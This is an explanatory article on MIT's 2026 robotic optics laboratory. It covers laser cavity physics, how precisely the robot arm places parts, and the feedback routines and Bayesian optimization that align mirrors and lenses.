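# MIT's robotic laboratory for optics experiments

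## The 2026 announcement and the optics needed to follow it

The robotic laboratory for optics experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) consists of a robotic arm, several cameras, small motorized tools and the software that runs them. It picks up lenses, mirrors and other parts, places them on a metal table, aligns them so that light follows the intended path, and realigns them after a disturbance. It can also take an experiment apart and build a different one from the same parts. MIT announced the system on September 17, 2026, in a university news article, Chu (2026), *Robotic lab sets up and runs optics experiments on demand*. In the main demonstration, the robot assembled a working laser from parts scattered over the table.

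Seou Choi and Sachin Vaidya led the project in Marin Soljačić's group at MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. Photonics Online's *Robotic Lab Sets Up And Runs Optics Experiments On Demand*, a reprint of the announcement, also lists Caio Silva and Shrish Choudhary of MIT, Shiekh Uddin of Nokia Bell Labs and Sajib Shuvo of Arizona State University. The seven had posted their technical paper, *A Framework for Closed-Loop Robotic Assembly, Alignment and Self-Recovery of Precision Optical Systems* (Choi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026), as a preprint in March, six months before the announcement. "Closed-loop" means that the system measures the result of each adjustment and uses that measurement to choose the next one. The team planned to present the work later in September at Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS), one of the main yearly robotics conferences.

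Vaidya, Uddin, Choudhary and Soljačić had also worked on an earlier robot, which Uddin, Vaidya and colleagues described in a May 2025 preprint, *AI-Driven Robotics for Optics*. They later published the work in *Science Advances*. The 2025 platform used language models to design experiments, whereas a person supplied the design for the 2026 laser.

The U.S. National Science Foundation supported both projects through its Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), and the U.S. Army Research Office supported them through MIT's Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies. For the 2026 work, Choi and colleagues also acknowledge Parviz Tayebati, MIT's undergraduate research program, the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium and a Korean doctoral scholarship for Choi. Some members of the group may profit from the technology. In the 2025 paper, six of the eight authors, including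 Vaidya and Soljačić, declared that they were seeking patent protection for some of its ideas and cited a U.S. provisional application. Such an application reserves a filing date for a year, but the patent office does not examine it and it gives no enforceable rights.

The arm has seven joints and stands on the table among the parts. Before any experiment, researchers mount each part by hand in a 3D-printed plastic housing of standard shape, so the gripper can hold a lens, a mirror or a camera in the same way. Magnets in the base keep the housing from sliding. Two cameras above the table locate the housings, another on the arm guides the grip, and cameras in the beam's path record where it lands. A marker on top of each housing identifies the part. Choi and colleagues used ArUco markers, simple black-and-white squares that encode only an identification number, although Photonics Online describes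 them as QR codes that hold the part's details.

The group built a motorized fine-adjustment tool that clips onto a standard optical mount and turns its knobs to make small changes of angle, following commands sent over Wi-Fi. A user can direct the whole system from a screen. When the user drags the icon of a mirror to a new spot and confirms, the arm moves the real mirror to match.

### What happens on an optical table

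In free-space optics, light travels through open air between separate parts rather than through a glass fiber or the channels of a chip. A laser supplies a narrow beam, mirrors redirect it, and lenses focus it to a point, spread it out or make it parallel again. A beam splitter, a partly reflecting piece of glass, lets some of the light through and reflects the rest at an angle, splitting the beam in two. A neutral density filter dims all colors about equally so that the light doesn't overwhelm a camera, and a band-pass filter blocks everything outside a narrow range of wavelengths. Somewhere along the path there is usually an object under study, perhaps a candidate material for a solar cell or a display, and a camera or detector at the end records how the object changed the light.

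Physicists, biologists and engineers depend on such tables. In the MIT thesis *Automated Fiber Coupling with Actuated Mirrors*, Vel notes that almost all experiments in atomic physics rely on precisely aligned lasers to cool, control and image atoms.

Uddin and colleagues reduce the plan for an experiment to a list that gives each part's identifier, two coordinates on the table and orientation. The height is the same for every part. A robot that follows this layout to within a fraction of a millimeter will often build an experiment that looks finished but doesn't work, because a mirror in the right place can still point slightly the wrong way.

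Researchers correct this with the knobs on the mount. A typical mirror mount has a fixed plate and a movable plate, with springs that pull the two together and two fine screws that hold them apart. One screw tips the mirror up or down, and the other turns it left or right. These movements are tiny, but their effect on the beam's position grows with distance. The reflected beam turns by twice the angle that the mirror does, so tilting the mirror by a tenth of a degree shifts the beam by 3.5 millimeters at a distance of one meter. Many camera sensors are only a few millimeters across. IAIFI likewise notes in its summary of the 2025 platform that an error of a fraction of a degree can make a beam miss a detector entirely.

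A beam has a position as well as a direction, and one mirror cannot set the two independently. Researchers therefore use two mirrors to steer the beam and two targets to align it, one near and one far. They turn the knobs on the mirror nearer the laser until the beam hits the near target, then adjust the other mirror until it hits the far one. The second adjustment moves the beam slightly off the near target, so they repeat the cycle, with smaller corrections each time, until the beam passes through both.

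Many laboratories already have motorized mounts that can turn the knobs. Someone still has to fetch the parts, place them correctly and get enough light through them to give the motors a usable signal. The arrangement also changes between experiments, so a machine built for one arrangement soon stops being useful. In the text that Photonics Online reprinted, Soljačić says manual setup takes "days or months depending on the complexity of the experiment". Vaidya says that people do the tuning "by feel". Both men are describing ordinary practice from experience and neither gives measured times, but their account would be familiar to anyone who has aligned a beam by hand.

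### How a laser cavity works

Hackaday's *2026 Frikkin Lasers Challenge* (2026) defines an optical cavity as two mirrors that reflect light back and forth many times. Some optical filters consist of only such a cavity. A laser cavity, or resonator, also contains a material that amplifies the light as it passes through.

In the MIT demonstration this material is a crystal of Nd:YAG, which is yttrium aluminum garnet with a small share of neodymium in it. The energy comes from an existing laser, whose light forms the pump beam. A lens focuses the pump beam through one of the mirrors, the in-coupler, onto a small spot inside the crystal. Neodymium atoms there absorb the light and hold its energy for a fraction of a millisecond. Some of them then release it as light of a longer wavelength, in every direction. (Nd:YAG typically absorbs at about 808 nanometers and emits at 1,064, both in the infrared.)

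Most of this light leaves through the sides of the crystal, but a little travels along the line between the mirrors. When that light passes an atom that still holds energy, it can trigger the atom to emit more light of the same wavelength in the same direction, an effect called stimulated emission. The strengthened light reflects off a mirror and crosses the crystal again. The mirror at the far end, the out-coupler, reflects most of the light and lets a small share through as the laser beam.

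The light grows only if it gains more than it loses in each round trip. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the out-coupler reflects 95 percent of the light and that dust and imperfect surfaces remove 1 percent of the rest. Each round trip then leaves 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, of the light, so the crystal must multiply it by at least 1.063 or so to make up the loss. If the crystal multiplies it by only 1.05, the light shrinks to less than a third of its original strength in 100 round trips. At 1.10, it grows about thirtyfold. In a cavity 75 millimeters long, 100 round trips take about 50 billionths of a second. The growth stops when the light drains energy from the crystal as fast as the pump beam replaces it.

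The laser's threshold is the pump power at which gain exactly balances loss. The crystal only glows faintly below the threshold, but above it a beam appears, and its power rises steadily with the pump power. A sharp bend in the graph of output against pump power is a standard sign of lasing, and Choi and colleagues recorded one for the cavity their robot built. Poor alignment raises the threshold because a tilted mirror adds to the losses. If the mirror tilts far enough, the threshold exceeds the power the pump can deliver and the beam disappears.

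The distance between the mirrors and their curvature matter as well. Light that starts slightly off the center line has to return toward it, or after some number of trips it will pass the edge of a mirror and escape. Curved mirrors can bring it back if their curvature suits the distance. To check this, one calculates a number for each mirror,

g = 1 − L/R,

where L is the distance between the mirrors and R is the mirror's radius of curvature, meaning the radius of the sphere that its surface would belong to. R is positive when the hollow side faces into the cavity. A flat mirror has an infinite R, so its g is 1. The cavity can hold the light if

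0 ≤ g₁·g₂ ≤ 1,

though at exactly 0 or 1 it does so only barely.

A hypothetical cavity with L = 75 mm has one flat mirror and one mirror with R = 100 mm. The flat mirror has g₁ = 1, and the curved one has g₂ = 1 − 75/100 = 0.25. Their product is 0.25, well inside the stable range. If someone moves the mirrors to 110 mm apart, g₂ and the product both become −0.1, and the light drifts outward until it is lost. Two flat mirrors give a product of exactly 1 at any distance. Nothing brings a stray ray back, and even the slightest tilt lets the light leak out.

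The formula assumes that the mirrors face each other squarely, so a cavity can satisfy it and still fail. In the invented cavity, the light follows the one line perpendicular to both mirrors. If the flat mirror tips by a tenth of a degree, that line tips with it and shifts by about 0.11 mm halfway between the mirrors, where a 1,064-nanometer laser beam would have a radius of only about 0.16 mm. Because the pump beam does not move, the laser light then crosses only part of the pumped region of the crystal, and the gain drops.

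### Beam shape and M²

After many round trips, the light in a cavity settles into a pattern, called a mode, that reproduces itself on each trip. The simplest is the fundamental mode, a single round spot that is brightest at its center and fades outward along a bell curve. Higher-order modes cover a larger area and have two or more bright patches with dark lines between them. Most users want the fundamental mode because a lens can focus it to a smaller spot.

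The mode depends on the alignment. When the energized spot in the crystal lies on the center line, the fundamental mode overlaps it best and draws the most energy, but a wider pattern may overlap it better if the spot lies to one side. Choi and colleagues observed the fundamental mode's single round spot when the crystal and mirrors were in line, and higher-order modes when they were slightly misaligned. A robot that stops as soon as it detects laser light may therefore have built a laser with the wrong beam.

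To tell a good beam from a poor one, software needs a number, and Choi and colleagues use the beam quality factor, M² (pronounced "M squared"). It compares how fast a beam spreads with how fast an ideal beam of the same minimum width would spread:

M² = π·w·θ/λ,

where w is the beam's radius at its narrowest point, θ is the angle at which its edge moves away from the center line, and λ is the wavelength. An ideal beam in the fundamental mode has M² = 1, and no beam can do better. At a wavelength of 1,064 nanometers, an ideal beam that is 0.12 mm in radius at its narrowest grows to a radius of about 2.8 mm over one meter. With M² = 2 it grows to about 5.6 mm. The simplest higher-order mode, two bright patches side by side, has M² = 3 along the line through the patches and 1 at right angles to it. A full measurement of M² takes the beam's width at several distances, because a single picture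 records how wide the beam is there and not how fast it is spreading.

### Four difficulties for a robot

Choi and colleagues name four difficulties that a general-purpose robot for free-space optics has to overcome, and they chose the laser cavity as their test because it involves all four. The choice is reasonable, but although a cavity requires very precise angles, theirs needed only ten parts, including cameras, and research tables often hold many more.

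One difficulty is that mirrors, lenses, crystals, filters and cameras differ in size, shape and how precisely they must be placed. A filter that is a millimeter to one side still works as long as the beam passes through it, but a lens that is off by the same amount bends the beam away from its path. The standard housing lets the robot grip all of these parts, but the software still has to position a lens more carefully than a filter.

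A harder problem is that the signal tends to vanish when alignment is even slightly off. According to Choi and colleagues, an error of tens to hundreds of micrometers in position, or less than a degree in angle, can make an optical system completely unusable. The robot then can't find the right direction by turning a knob and checking whether the light gets brighter, because a small turn either way still gives a reading of zero. Blind search is slow as well. The cavity's two mirrors have four knobs between them. If each knob had just 20 settings, and the laser worked at only one combination, there would be 160,000 combinations to try. The group avoids this by aligning most of the parts before there is any laser light, guided by the pump beam and its reflections, which remain visible to a camera over a much wider range of errors.

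The goals also change from part to part. One component is adjusted to center a beam on a camera, another to overlap two beams, and the finished cavity to raise the power or select a mode. No single score covers all these goals, and the scores can conflict because the brightest beam the software can find may be in a higher-order mode. Someone has to define what the software should measure at each step and when the result is good enough.

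Finally, experiments drift out of alignment when vibration, temperature changes or people bumping into the setup move its parts. In most laboratories, a researcher notices that the signal has dropped, works out which part has moved and readjusts it. A robot running an experiment unattended has to do the same, so it must record where every part was and what the beam looked like while the setup was working.

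## Calculated tolerances: how exactly each part must sit and what the robot can manage

A part's tolerance is the largest error in its position or angle at which the experiment still works. If the arm could place every part within its tolerance, it could build an experiment from the layout alone. The arm can place some parts of a laser this precisely but not others, so the system also needs to measure and correct the remaining errors.

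### The equipment

The arm is UFACTORY's xArm 7, which sells for about $10,000. It can lift 3.5 kg, far more than a small lens or mirror in a plastic housing weighs. UFACTORY lists a reach of 70 cm, while the MIT group works with 61 cm. The difference may be because the gripper has to point downward to set parts on the table, which keeps the arm from extending fully.

Six joints are enough to bring a gripper to any position and angle within reach. With a seventh, the arm can hold the gripper still while its elbow moves, which helps on a table crowded with parts. The arm can also reach the same position with many different combinations of joint angles, each with slightly different errors. On the 2025 platform, Uddin and colleagues returned the arm to a fixed home position before every operation so that the control software would choose its joint angles consistently.

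The two cameras above the table have 4K resolution. The software calculates a housing's position and orientation from where the corners of its ArUco marker fall in the image. On the 2025 platform the cameras were 23 cm apart, and the group calibrated them by photographing a checkerboard at various places on the table. A 4K image is 3,840 pixels wide, so if it spans 1.2 meters of table, each pixel covers about 0.3 mm. Software can locate a sharp corner to a fraction of a pixel, but small errors affect the calculated orientation more than the position. If the marker is 3 cm wide and the measured position of one corner is off by 0.1 mm, the orientation is off by about 0.2°.

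Height is harder to measure from above. Two cameras find it by comparing the part's position in their images, and the error grows as the cameras get farther from the part or closer together. When they are one meter from the part and 23 cm apart, a sideways error of 0.3 mm becomes a height error of about 1.3 mm. The camera on the arm therefore has a LiDAR sensor, which measures distance with reflected laser light. The arm moves until the marker is centered in this camera's view, the sensor measures the height, and the arm then lowers the gripper.

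The robot places the beam detection cameras in the path of the light as it would any other part. The alignment software uses their images to measure the beam's position, shape and brightness.

For the 2025 platform, Uddin and colleagues printed the housings in polylactic acid, an ordinary plastic, and gave them an indentation that fits the gripper's claws. Each base had magnets and a rubber underside that helped keep it in place when the robot pushed a tool against the mount.

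The fine-adjustment tool has up to three motors, one for each knob on the mount. Mounts usually have two knobs, but some have a third. The tool stays clipped to the mount, so the arm can let go and do something else while the motors turn. With the older version, the arm had to carry the tool to each mount and hold it there.

A knob gives fine control over the mirror's angle. On a typical good mount, the knob's screw advances 0.25 mm per turn and pushes on the movable plate 40 mm from the pivot. A full turn then tilts the mirror by 0.36°, and one degree of rotation tilts it by only 0.001°. Even a cheap motor that stops within a few degrees of its target can set the mirror far more precisely than the arm can.

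In Chu's article, Vaidya says that the tool is "at least as precise as a human" and in fact much more precise. He gives no measurement, but the screw's gearing makes this easy to believe. The 2025 preprint put the older tool's precision at better than one arcminute, or a sixtieth of a degree. That figure is modest, since turning the knob of the screw described above by about 17 degrees changes the angle by one arcminute. The matching caption in *Science Advances* gives no figure.

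Chu also writes that the system tunes the angle and position of mirrors and lenses with "micron-scale precision". This description fits the knobs, since one degree of rotation moves the screw in the example by 0.7 micrometers, but the arm, which positions the lenses, is much less precise.

### How closely the arm places a part

UFACTORY gives the xArm 7 a repeatability of ±0.1 mm, which measures how closely the arm returns to the same point when it repeats a command. A highly repeatable arm can still return each time to a point 2 mm from the right one. The figure also covers only the arm itself, whereas an optics robot has to find, grip, carry and release a part, and each step can add an error.

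Uddin and colleagues measured the whole process on the 2025 platform. They had the robot move an object back and forth between two points 5 cm apart and recorded its position and orientation after each placement. They found errors of ±0.5 mm and ±0.2°, so the position error was five times the maker's figure. They do not say whether these are standard deviations or outer limits. If they are standard deviations, roughly a third of placements miss by more than that in any one direction.

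The test was also easier than real assembly in some ways. The object moved only 5 cm each time, while the arm works over distances of up to 61 cm, and arms often become less accurate near full stretch. The object's orientation at each point was also the same every time. The figures are a useful guide to the performance of the 2026 system, which uses the same model of arm, but the group measured them on the earlier machine. In *Science Advances*, Uddin and colleagues say that repeatability over whole experiments still needs more systematic study.

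They trace the occasional larger errors to two causes. One is the magnets that hold a part steady once it is placed. These pull on the table with varying strength and can shift a base as it lands. The other is wear on the gripper's rubber pads, which lets the housing slip. To catch such errors, the 2025 platform checked each part's position after placing it and tried again if the part was more than 0.5 mm from its target. Most parts needed only one attempt.

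A more precise arm would not help much. UFACTORY lists another model, the 850, with a repeatability of ±0.02 mm. If the current arm's 0.1 mm error is independent of the other errors, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the other errors alone come to √(0.5² − 0.1²), or about 0.49 mm. Switching to the 850 would then reduce the placement error only from 0.5 mm to about 0.49 mm, while better bases, pads or cameras could reduce it more.

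Choi and colleagues also point out that the person who mounts a part in its housing may set it slightly off center or at a slight angle. The cameras above the table cannot detect this error because they measure the marker on top of the housing, not the mirror inside, so it shows up only in the path of the beam. If the mirror sits half a degree askew, the robot can place the housing perfectly and still send the beam in the wrong direction. A mirror that leans forward or back also misdirects the beam, and the measured ±0.2° does not account for this because it covers only rotation in the plane of the table.

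### What the parts require

Choi and colleagues calculated how far each part of their laser could be out of place under two criteria. The first requires only that the beam stay in view of the camera that records it, and placement guided by the robot's vision is accurate enough for that. The second is stricter, and vision is not accurate enough to meet it for the parts of the laser cavity, so the robot has to adjust those using feedback from the beam. The paper plots the tolerances without listing them as numbers, but simple geometry gives an idea of their size.

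Take a mirror that the arm has placed with an error of 0.2°. The reflected beam turns by twice that angle, 0.4°, so after 30 cm it has moved sideways by

300 mm × tan(0.4°) ≈ 2.1 mm.

A beam aimed at the middle of a camera sensor 6 mm wide can be off by up to 3 mm before it misses. The camera still records the beam, so the mirror narrowly meets the first criterion. At 50 cm, the beam shifts by 3.5 mm and misses the sensor.

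Errors also add up along the path. Suppose a second mirror stands 30 cm after the first, and the camera 30 cm after that. An error of 0.2° in the first mirror moves the beam by 4.2 mm at the camera, and the same error in the second can add another 2.1 mm. A robot that placed all its parts before checking the beam could easily lose the beam. If the robot corrects each mirror before placing the next, it has to correct only one new error at a time.

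The invented cavity from the earlier example has a flat mirror and a curved one 75 mm apart, and the curved mirror has a radius of curvature of 100 mm. Halfway between the mirrors, the laser beam has a radius of about 0.16 mm. The table shows how the arm's typical errors affect this cavity and a few other parts.

| Part | Effect of a 0.5 mm error | Effect of a 0.2° error |
|---|---|---|
| Flat mirror turning a beam by 90° | Beam shifts by up to 0.7 mm, at any distance | Beam shifts by 2.1 mm after 30 cm |
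| Lens focusing a parallel beam | Focus moves by 0.5 mm if the lens is off to the side | Almost none |
| Filter | None if the beam still passes through | Almost none |
| Flat cavity mirror | Almost none | Laser's center line shifts by 0.22 mm halfway along |
| Curved cavity mirror | Center line shifts by 0.5 mm if the mirror is off to the side | Center line shifts by 0.35 mm |

A lens is sensitive to position and a flat mirror mainly to angle, while a curved mirror is sensitive to both. The direction of the error matters too. If the curved mirror is 0.5 mm too far from the flat one, the cavity is 75.5 mm long instead of 75 mm, and the product g₁·g₂ falls only from 0.25 to 0.245. If it is instead 0.5 mm off to one side, the center line moves by about three times the beam's radius.

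The lens that focuses the pump beam must be placed just as precisely. If it is 0.5 mm to one side, the beam energizes a spot in the crystal that the laser light barely reaches, even if both cavity mirrors are perfectly aligned. All the shifts in the last two rows except the "almost none" are also larger than the beam's radius, so the arm can place a part as accurately as it normally does and the cavity may still produce no laser light.

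The flat mirror's angle must be accurate to about 0.015° to keep the center line within a tenth of the beam's radius, or 0.016 mm. The arm's 0.2° is more than ten times too coarse for this, but 0.015° corresponds to 15 degrees of rotation on the knob in the earlier example, which a small motor can easily manage.

The knobs can also correct errors in position. If the curved mirror sits 0.5 mm to one side, tilting it by 0.29°, about four-fifths of a turn of the knob, brings the center line back into place. The light then strikes the mirror half a millimeter from its middle, which does no harm on a mirror a centimeter or more across. The arm therefore doesn't have to place the cavity mirrors to within hundredths of a millimeter, as long as the knobs can correct the remaining error.

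A tolerance calculation is good for ruling out methods. If a mirror has to be right to 0.015° and the arm's placements scatter by 0.2°, placement alone will rarely produce a well-aligned cavity, and better planning software won't change that. The calculation is much weaker evidence that a robot will succeed. A part that passes the first criterion gives the camera a beam to record, but the software may still adjust the part in the wrong direction, settle on a poor alignment or take hours to find a good one. The result also depends on which errors the model includes. Moving one part at a time misses the combined effect of several small errors, and assuming perfect parts leaves out faults such as a crookedly mounted mirror. The group had to run the robot to find out how often it succeeds and how long it takes.

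### From coarse to fine

No single sensor or motor covers the whole range of tasks, from picking up a part that could lie anywhere on the table to setting a mirror within a hundredth of a degree. A camera that views a square meter can't resolve a few micrometers. A motor turning a mount's knob moves the mirror only 0.36° per turn, so it would need 250 turns to swing the mirror through 90°, and the mount's screws would reach the end of their travel long before that.

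The group therefore works in steps, each of which must leave an error small enough for the next to handle. The robot first uses the cameras above the table and on the arm to place a part to within about half a millimeter and a fifth of a degree, which is usually enough for the beam to reach a beam detection camera. It then uses the detected beam as a guide while moving lenses with the arm and turning mirror knobs with the fine-adjustment tool.

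Precision improves most when the cameras switch from tracking the housings to tracking the beam. With pixels 5 micrometers wide, a common size, a beam detection camera 30 cm from a mirror registers a one-pixel shift when the mirror turns by about 0.0005°, some 400 times finer than the ±0.2° for placement. Such small turns are detectable because the beam's shift grows with distance from the mirror. Tracking the beam also detects errors that the overhead cameras miss, such as a mirror tilted inside its housing.

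The process is most likely to fail between placing the mirror and getting the first image of the beam. The mirror's angle must be within 0.29° of the right value for the beam to hit the 6 mm sensor 30 cm away, and the arm's typical error is 0.2°. A longer path, a smaller sensor or a badly mounted mirror would use up that margin, and the robot would then have to search for the beam before aligning it. A designer can avoid this by using short paths and large sensors, or by placing a camera close to the mirror first and then moving it farther away, much as people do with two targets.

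### What the housings cost

The standard housings take up a lot of room. Uddin and colleagues allowed each part a rectangle of 7.5 by 6.4 cm when checking layouts for the 2025 platform, although many common lenses and mirrors are only 2.5 cm across. The parts also had to stay at least 15 cm from the center of the arm's base and within its 61 cm reach. The ring between these limits has an area of about 1.1 square meters, equal to that of more than 200 such rectangles. Far fewer parts fit in an experiment because the beams need clear paths between them and the gripper needs space around each one.

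The size of the housings limits the choice of optics as well as the number of parts. If a mirror, a crystal and a second mirror stand in a row, each in the middle of a housing 6.4 cm deep, the two mirrors are at least 12.8 cm apart, so the invented 75 mm cavity would not fit. Moving its mirrors 12.8 cm apart would make g₁·g₂ negative. The cavity could then no longer hold the light, and the designer would have to choose a curved mirror with a longer radius. Mounting the mirrors near the edges of their housings would ease the problem. Choi and colleagues list smaller housings among the improvements that would let the system build larger experiments.

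The 2025 platform's layouts put every part at the same height. This suits many experiments, but it excludes those that send a beam up to a second level or down into a sample from above. Uddin and colleagues list three-dimensional arrangements as future work.

Someone has to mount the parts, print the housings, give each housing its own marker and tell the software which marker belongs to which part. The 2025 platform's marker set had more than 800 codes, so a laboratory is unlikely to run out. The fine-adjustment tools and beam detection cameras also need power. Choi and colleagues would like to charge them wirelessly on the table, which suggests that people still have to charge them.

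A laboratory does most of this work once per part and can then reuse the part in many experiments, so the effort makes more sense for common lenses and mirrors than for a special component needed only once. Reuse also makes careful mounting worthwhile, because a mirror that sits crooked in its housing causes the same error in every experiment, and the robot has to correct it each time with the beam.

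## Bench tests of single alignment steps

Choi and colleagues wrote two routines that use the beam to correct the remaining placement error. In spatial optimization, the arm moves a part sideways until the beam hits its target on a camera. Angular optimization turns a mirror's knobs until two beams overlap. The group tested each routine from a range of starting positions.

### Spatial optimization

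Suppose the arm has just placed a lens in the beam. The center of the lens is slightly to one side, so the lens bends the beam and the spot lands away from its target on the camera. The software can measure the spot's error, but it doesn't know how far the lens is out of place or how far the spot moves for each millimeter of lens movement. The robot finds out by making a small test movement:

1. The camera measures the spot's distance from the target, y.
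2. The arm moves the lens sideways by a known distance, Δx.
3. The camera measures how far the spot has shifted, Δy. The spot is now y + Δy from the target.
4. The arm moves the lens by −Δx(y + Δy)/Δy.
5. The camera measures the spot again, and the routine repeats until the distance to the target is smaller than the beam waist, which is the beam's radius at its narrowest point.

For example, the spot starts 1.0 mm from the target. The arm moves the lens by 0.5 mm and the spot shifts by 0.4 mm in the wrong direction, to 1.4 mm. Each millimeter of lens movement therefore shifts the spot by 0.8 mm, and the correction is

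−0.5 × (1.0 + 0.4)/0.4 = −1.75 mm.

The lens ends up 1.25 mm from where it started, on the opposite side from the test movement. If the spot moves 0.8 mm per millimeter of lens movement, it is now on target.

Choi and colleagues describe the formula as a first-order version of Newton's method, which finds where a curve crosses zero by following its slope. The software gets the slope from two camera measurements, so it doesn't need the lens's focal length or its distance from the camera. The routine also corrects for a lens that sits off center in its housing.

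Moving an ideal thin lens sideways by x shifts the spot in proportion, by x·D/f, where f is the focal length and D is the distance from the lens to the camera. A focal length of 100 mm and a camera 80 mm behind the lens would give the 0.8 in the example.

Choi and colleagues made the test movement larger than the arm's own error but small enough to keep the beam on the camera. If the arm moves the lens by only 0.4 mm when the software commands 0.5 mm, the spot shifts by 0.32 mm and the software underestimates the slope. It then overcorrects and leaves the spot 0.33 mm past the target, which is a third of the original error. Another round can reduce this further. With a test movement of 0.1 mm, an error of the same size could keep the lens from moving at all, and the formula would then divide by zero.

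The straight-line assumption also fails if the beam passes near the edge of a lens, where real lenses bend light more strongly than the simple formula predicts, or if the housing blocks part of the beam, which shifts the center of the remaining light even though the beam's direction hasn't changed. For parts that barely affect the beam's position, camera noise can make the correction far too large. If a filter moves by 0.5 mm and noise makes the spot appear to shift by 0.01 mm, the formula gives a correction of about 50 mm. The routine is therefore useful only for parts that steer the beam when they move sideways, and it would be sensible to limit how far the arm can move in one step.

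The stopping rule is fairly loose. An optical fiber that accepts only an identical beam would take in at most 37 percent of the light if the beam missed by one beam radius. The rule is good enough to prepare for the next step, but it doesn't guarantee an efficient laser.

### Measured precision

The group tested the routine on the out-coupler and the lens that focuses the pump beam, starting each part at various distances from its correct position.

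| Part | Starting position | Final precision of the part | Final precision of the beam's center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-coupler | −5 to 5 mm | ±0.28 mm | ±0.14 mm |
| Lens | −1.25 to 0.75 mm | ±0.074 mm | ±0.31 mm |

The lens's final position error was just over a quarter of the out-coupler's, but its beam error was more than twice as large, probably because the two parts steer the beam by different amounts. If the beam error comes entirely from the part's position, each millimeter of movement shifts the spot by about 4.2 mm for the lens and 0.5 mm for the out-coupler. A mirror with one curved face acts as a weak lens on the light passing through it, which would be consistent with the out-coupler's smaller shift.

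The same difference may explain the starting ranges. A lens 1.25 mm out of place would shift the spot by about 5 mm, enough to move it off some camera sensors. An out-coupler 5 mm out of place would shift it by only 2.5 mm.

The placement error measured on the 2025 platform was ±0.5 mm, so feedback from the beam made the lens's position nearly seven times more precise and the out-coupler's less than twice as precise. The lens figure is slightly better than the ±0.1 mm repeatability that the arm's maker lists. This is possible because the arm repeats a bad placement until the camera shows that the spot is close enough. The comparison is approximate because Choi and colleagues don't say how many runs the table covers or whether the ± figures are standard deviations.

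In the hypothetical 75 mm cavity, the laser beam has a radius of about 0.16 mm. If the lens were 0.074 mm out of position, the pump beam would still overlap much of the laser light. A 0.28 mm error in the curved mirror's position would move the cavity's center line by more than the beam's radius. The fine-adjustment tool could correct this by turning the knob a little under half a turn, which would tilt the mirror about 0.16°.

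### Is the precision "micron-scale"?

The measured placement precision is 74 micrometers (microns) for the lens and 280 for the out-coupler. Choi and colleagues accurately call this "sub-millimeter" precision. Chu's article uses the phrase "micron-scale precision" for lenses as well as mirrors, but the robot positions parts less precisely than that.

The phrase probably comes from the group's earlier descriptions of the motorized tool. In the 2025 preprint, Uddin and colleagues used "micrometer-scale" for the tool's adjustments to the knobs and "sub-millimeter" for placement by the arm. Their abstract for an American Physical Society meeting also distinguishes "sub-millimeter accuracy" in assembly from "micron-scale fine alignment using a robotic tool", but the article's sentence merges the two.

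"Micron-scale" could describe either the tool's adjustments or how finely a camera can measure the position of a spot. An experiment that needs a lens within 5 micrometers of its target would require a motorized stage or some other device that the MIT group has not demonstrated.

### Angular optimization

The angular test used a cavity made of two mirrors, the in-coupler and the out-coupler, each of which lets some of the pump beam through. The primary beam passes straight through both. The secondary beam passes through the in-coupler, reflects off the out-coupler and then the in-coupler, and leaves through the out-coupler. When the mirrors are properly aligned, the two beams follow the same path and their spots on the camera coincide.

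If two flat mirrors are 75 mm apart, with the out-coupler square to the beam and the camera 225 mm beyond it, tilting the in-coupler by 0.2° sends the secondary beam out at 0.4° to the primary beam. The two beams then land about 2.1 mm apart on the camera. Turning the in-coupler's knobs moves the secondary spot but barely moves the primary spot, so the distance between them measures the misalignment.

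The secondary beam is usually much fainter because it loses light at two extra reflections. If the primary beam is ten times brighter and the spots are 2.1 mm apart, the center of all the light on the camera is only 0.19 mm from the primary spot. The secondary beam would therefore barely shift the position found by software that looked only for this center.

The group solved this with image subtraction. Before the arm places the in-coupler, the camera records a reference image that contains only the primary beam. The software subtracts this image from each new one, pixel by pixel, and calculates the center of the light that remains. For the out-coupler the group used a similar method, with a beam splitter directing both beams to a camera. (The faintness is also evident from the published picture, which Choi and colleagues processed with a logarithmic formula that raises a pixel at 10 percent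 of full brightness to 29 percent.)

Subtraction works best when the primary beam looks the same in both images. The in-coupler reflects some of the light, making the primary beam dimmer than in the reference, and the pump laser's power may also fluctuate. If a primary beam ten times as bright as the secondary loses 5 percent of its light, subtraction leaves a dark patch half as strong as the secondary spot. Software can remove this patch by discarding negative values, but this becomes less reliable as the spots begin to overlap. Overlapping beams also interfere, producing light and dark bands that simple subtraction cannot account for.

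The routine worked in the group's test despite these problems. Choi and colleagues also report that it works well for beams far from the ideal bell-curve shape. That is plausible, since the center of an irregular patch of light is as easy to calculate as that of a round one, but they give no separate success rate for irregular beams.

### How the software chooses the knob turns

The camera measures the distance between the spots, but the software still has to select which knob to turn and by how much. *Automatic Optical Alignment Using Projective Geometry* (2026) describes the general problem that turning one knob in an optics experiment usually changes both the beam's position and its direction at the target. Choi and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model from the trials so far and uses it to pick the next one.

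According to Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, the method has two main components. One is a model that predicts the result at every setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The other is an acquisition function, a formula that scores how useful it would be to try each setting. For angular optimization, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. The tool tries a few knob settings, and the camera measures the distance between the spots at each one.
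2. The software fits the model to these measurements.
3. The acquisition function scores the untested settings, and the tool turns the knobs to the one with the highest score.
4. The camera measures the new distance, and the software adds it to the model.
5. The process repeats until the spots are close enough or the allowed number of trials runs out.

The model is normally a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Suppose that, before any trial, the model predicts a distance of 2.0 mm at every setting, with an uncertainty of 1.0 mm. The first trial gives 1.2 mm. If the model assumes a correlation of 0.8 between that setting and one nearby, its new prediction for the nearby setting is

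2.0 + 0.8 × (1.2 − 2.0) = 1.36 mm,

and the uncertainty falls to 1.0 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 mm. For a distant setting with a correlation of only 0.1, the prediction is 1.92 mm and the uncertainty remains almost 1.0 mm. One trial has therefore told the software quite a lot about similar settings and very little about the rest.

Frazier says that the most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero. Choi and colleagues don't specify which function they used, but expected improvement illustrates the principle. Suppose the best distance so far is 0.8 mm, and the model predicts 0.7 ± 0.05 mm for a small turn of the knob and 0.9 ± 0.5 mm for a large one. The small turn will probably help a little, and its expected improvement is 0.10 mm. The large turn will probably make the distance worse,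 but it has a reasonable chance of making it much better, so its expected improvement is 0.15 mm and the software tries it.

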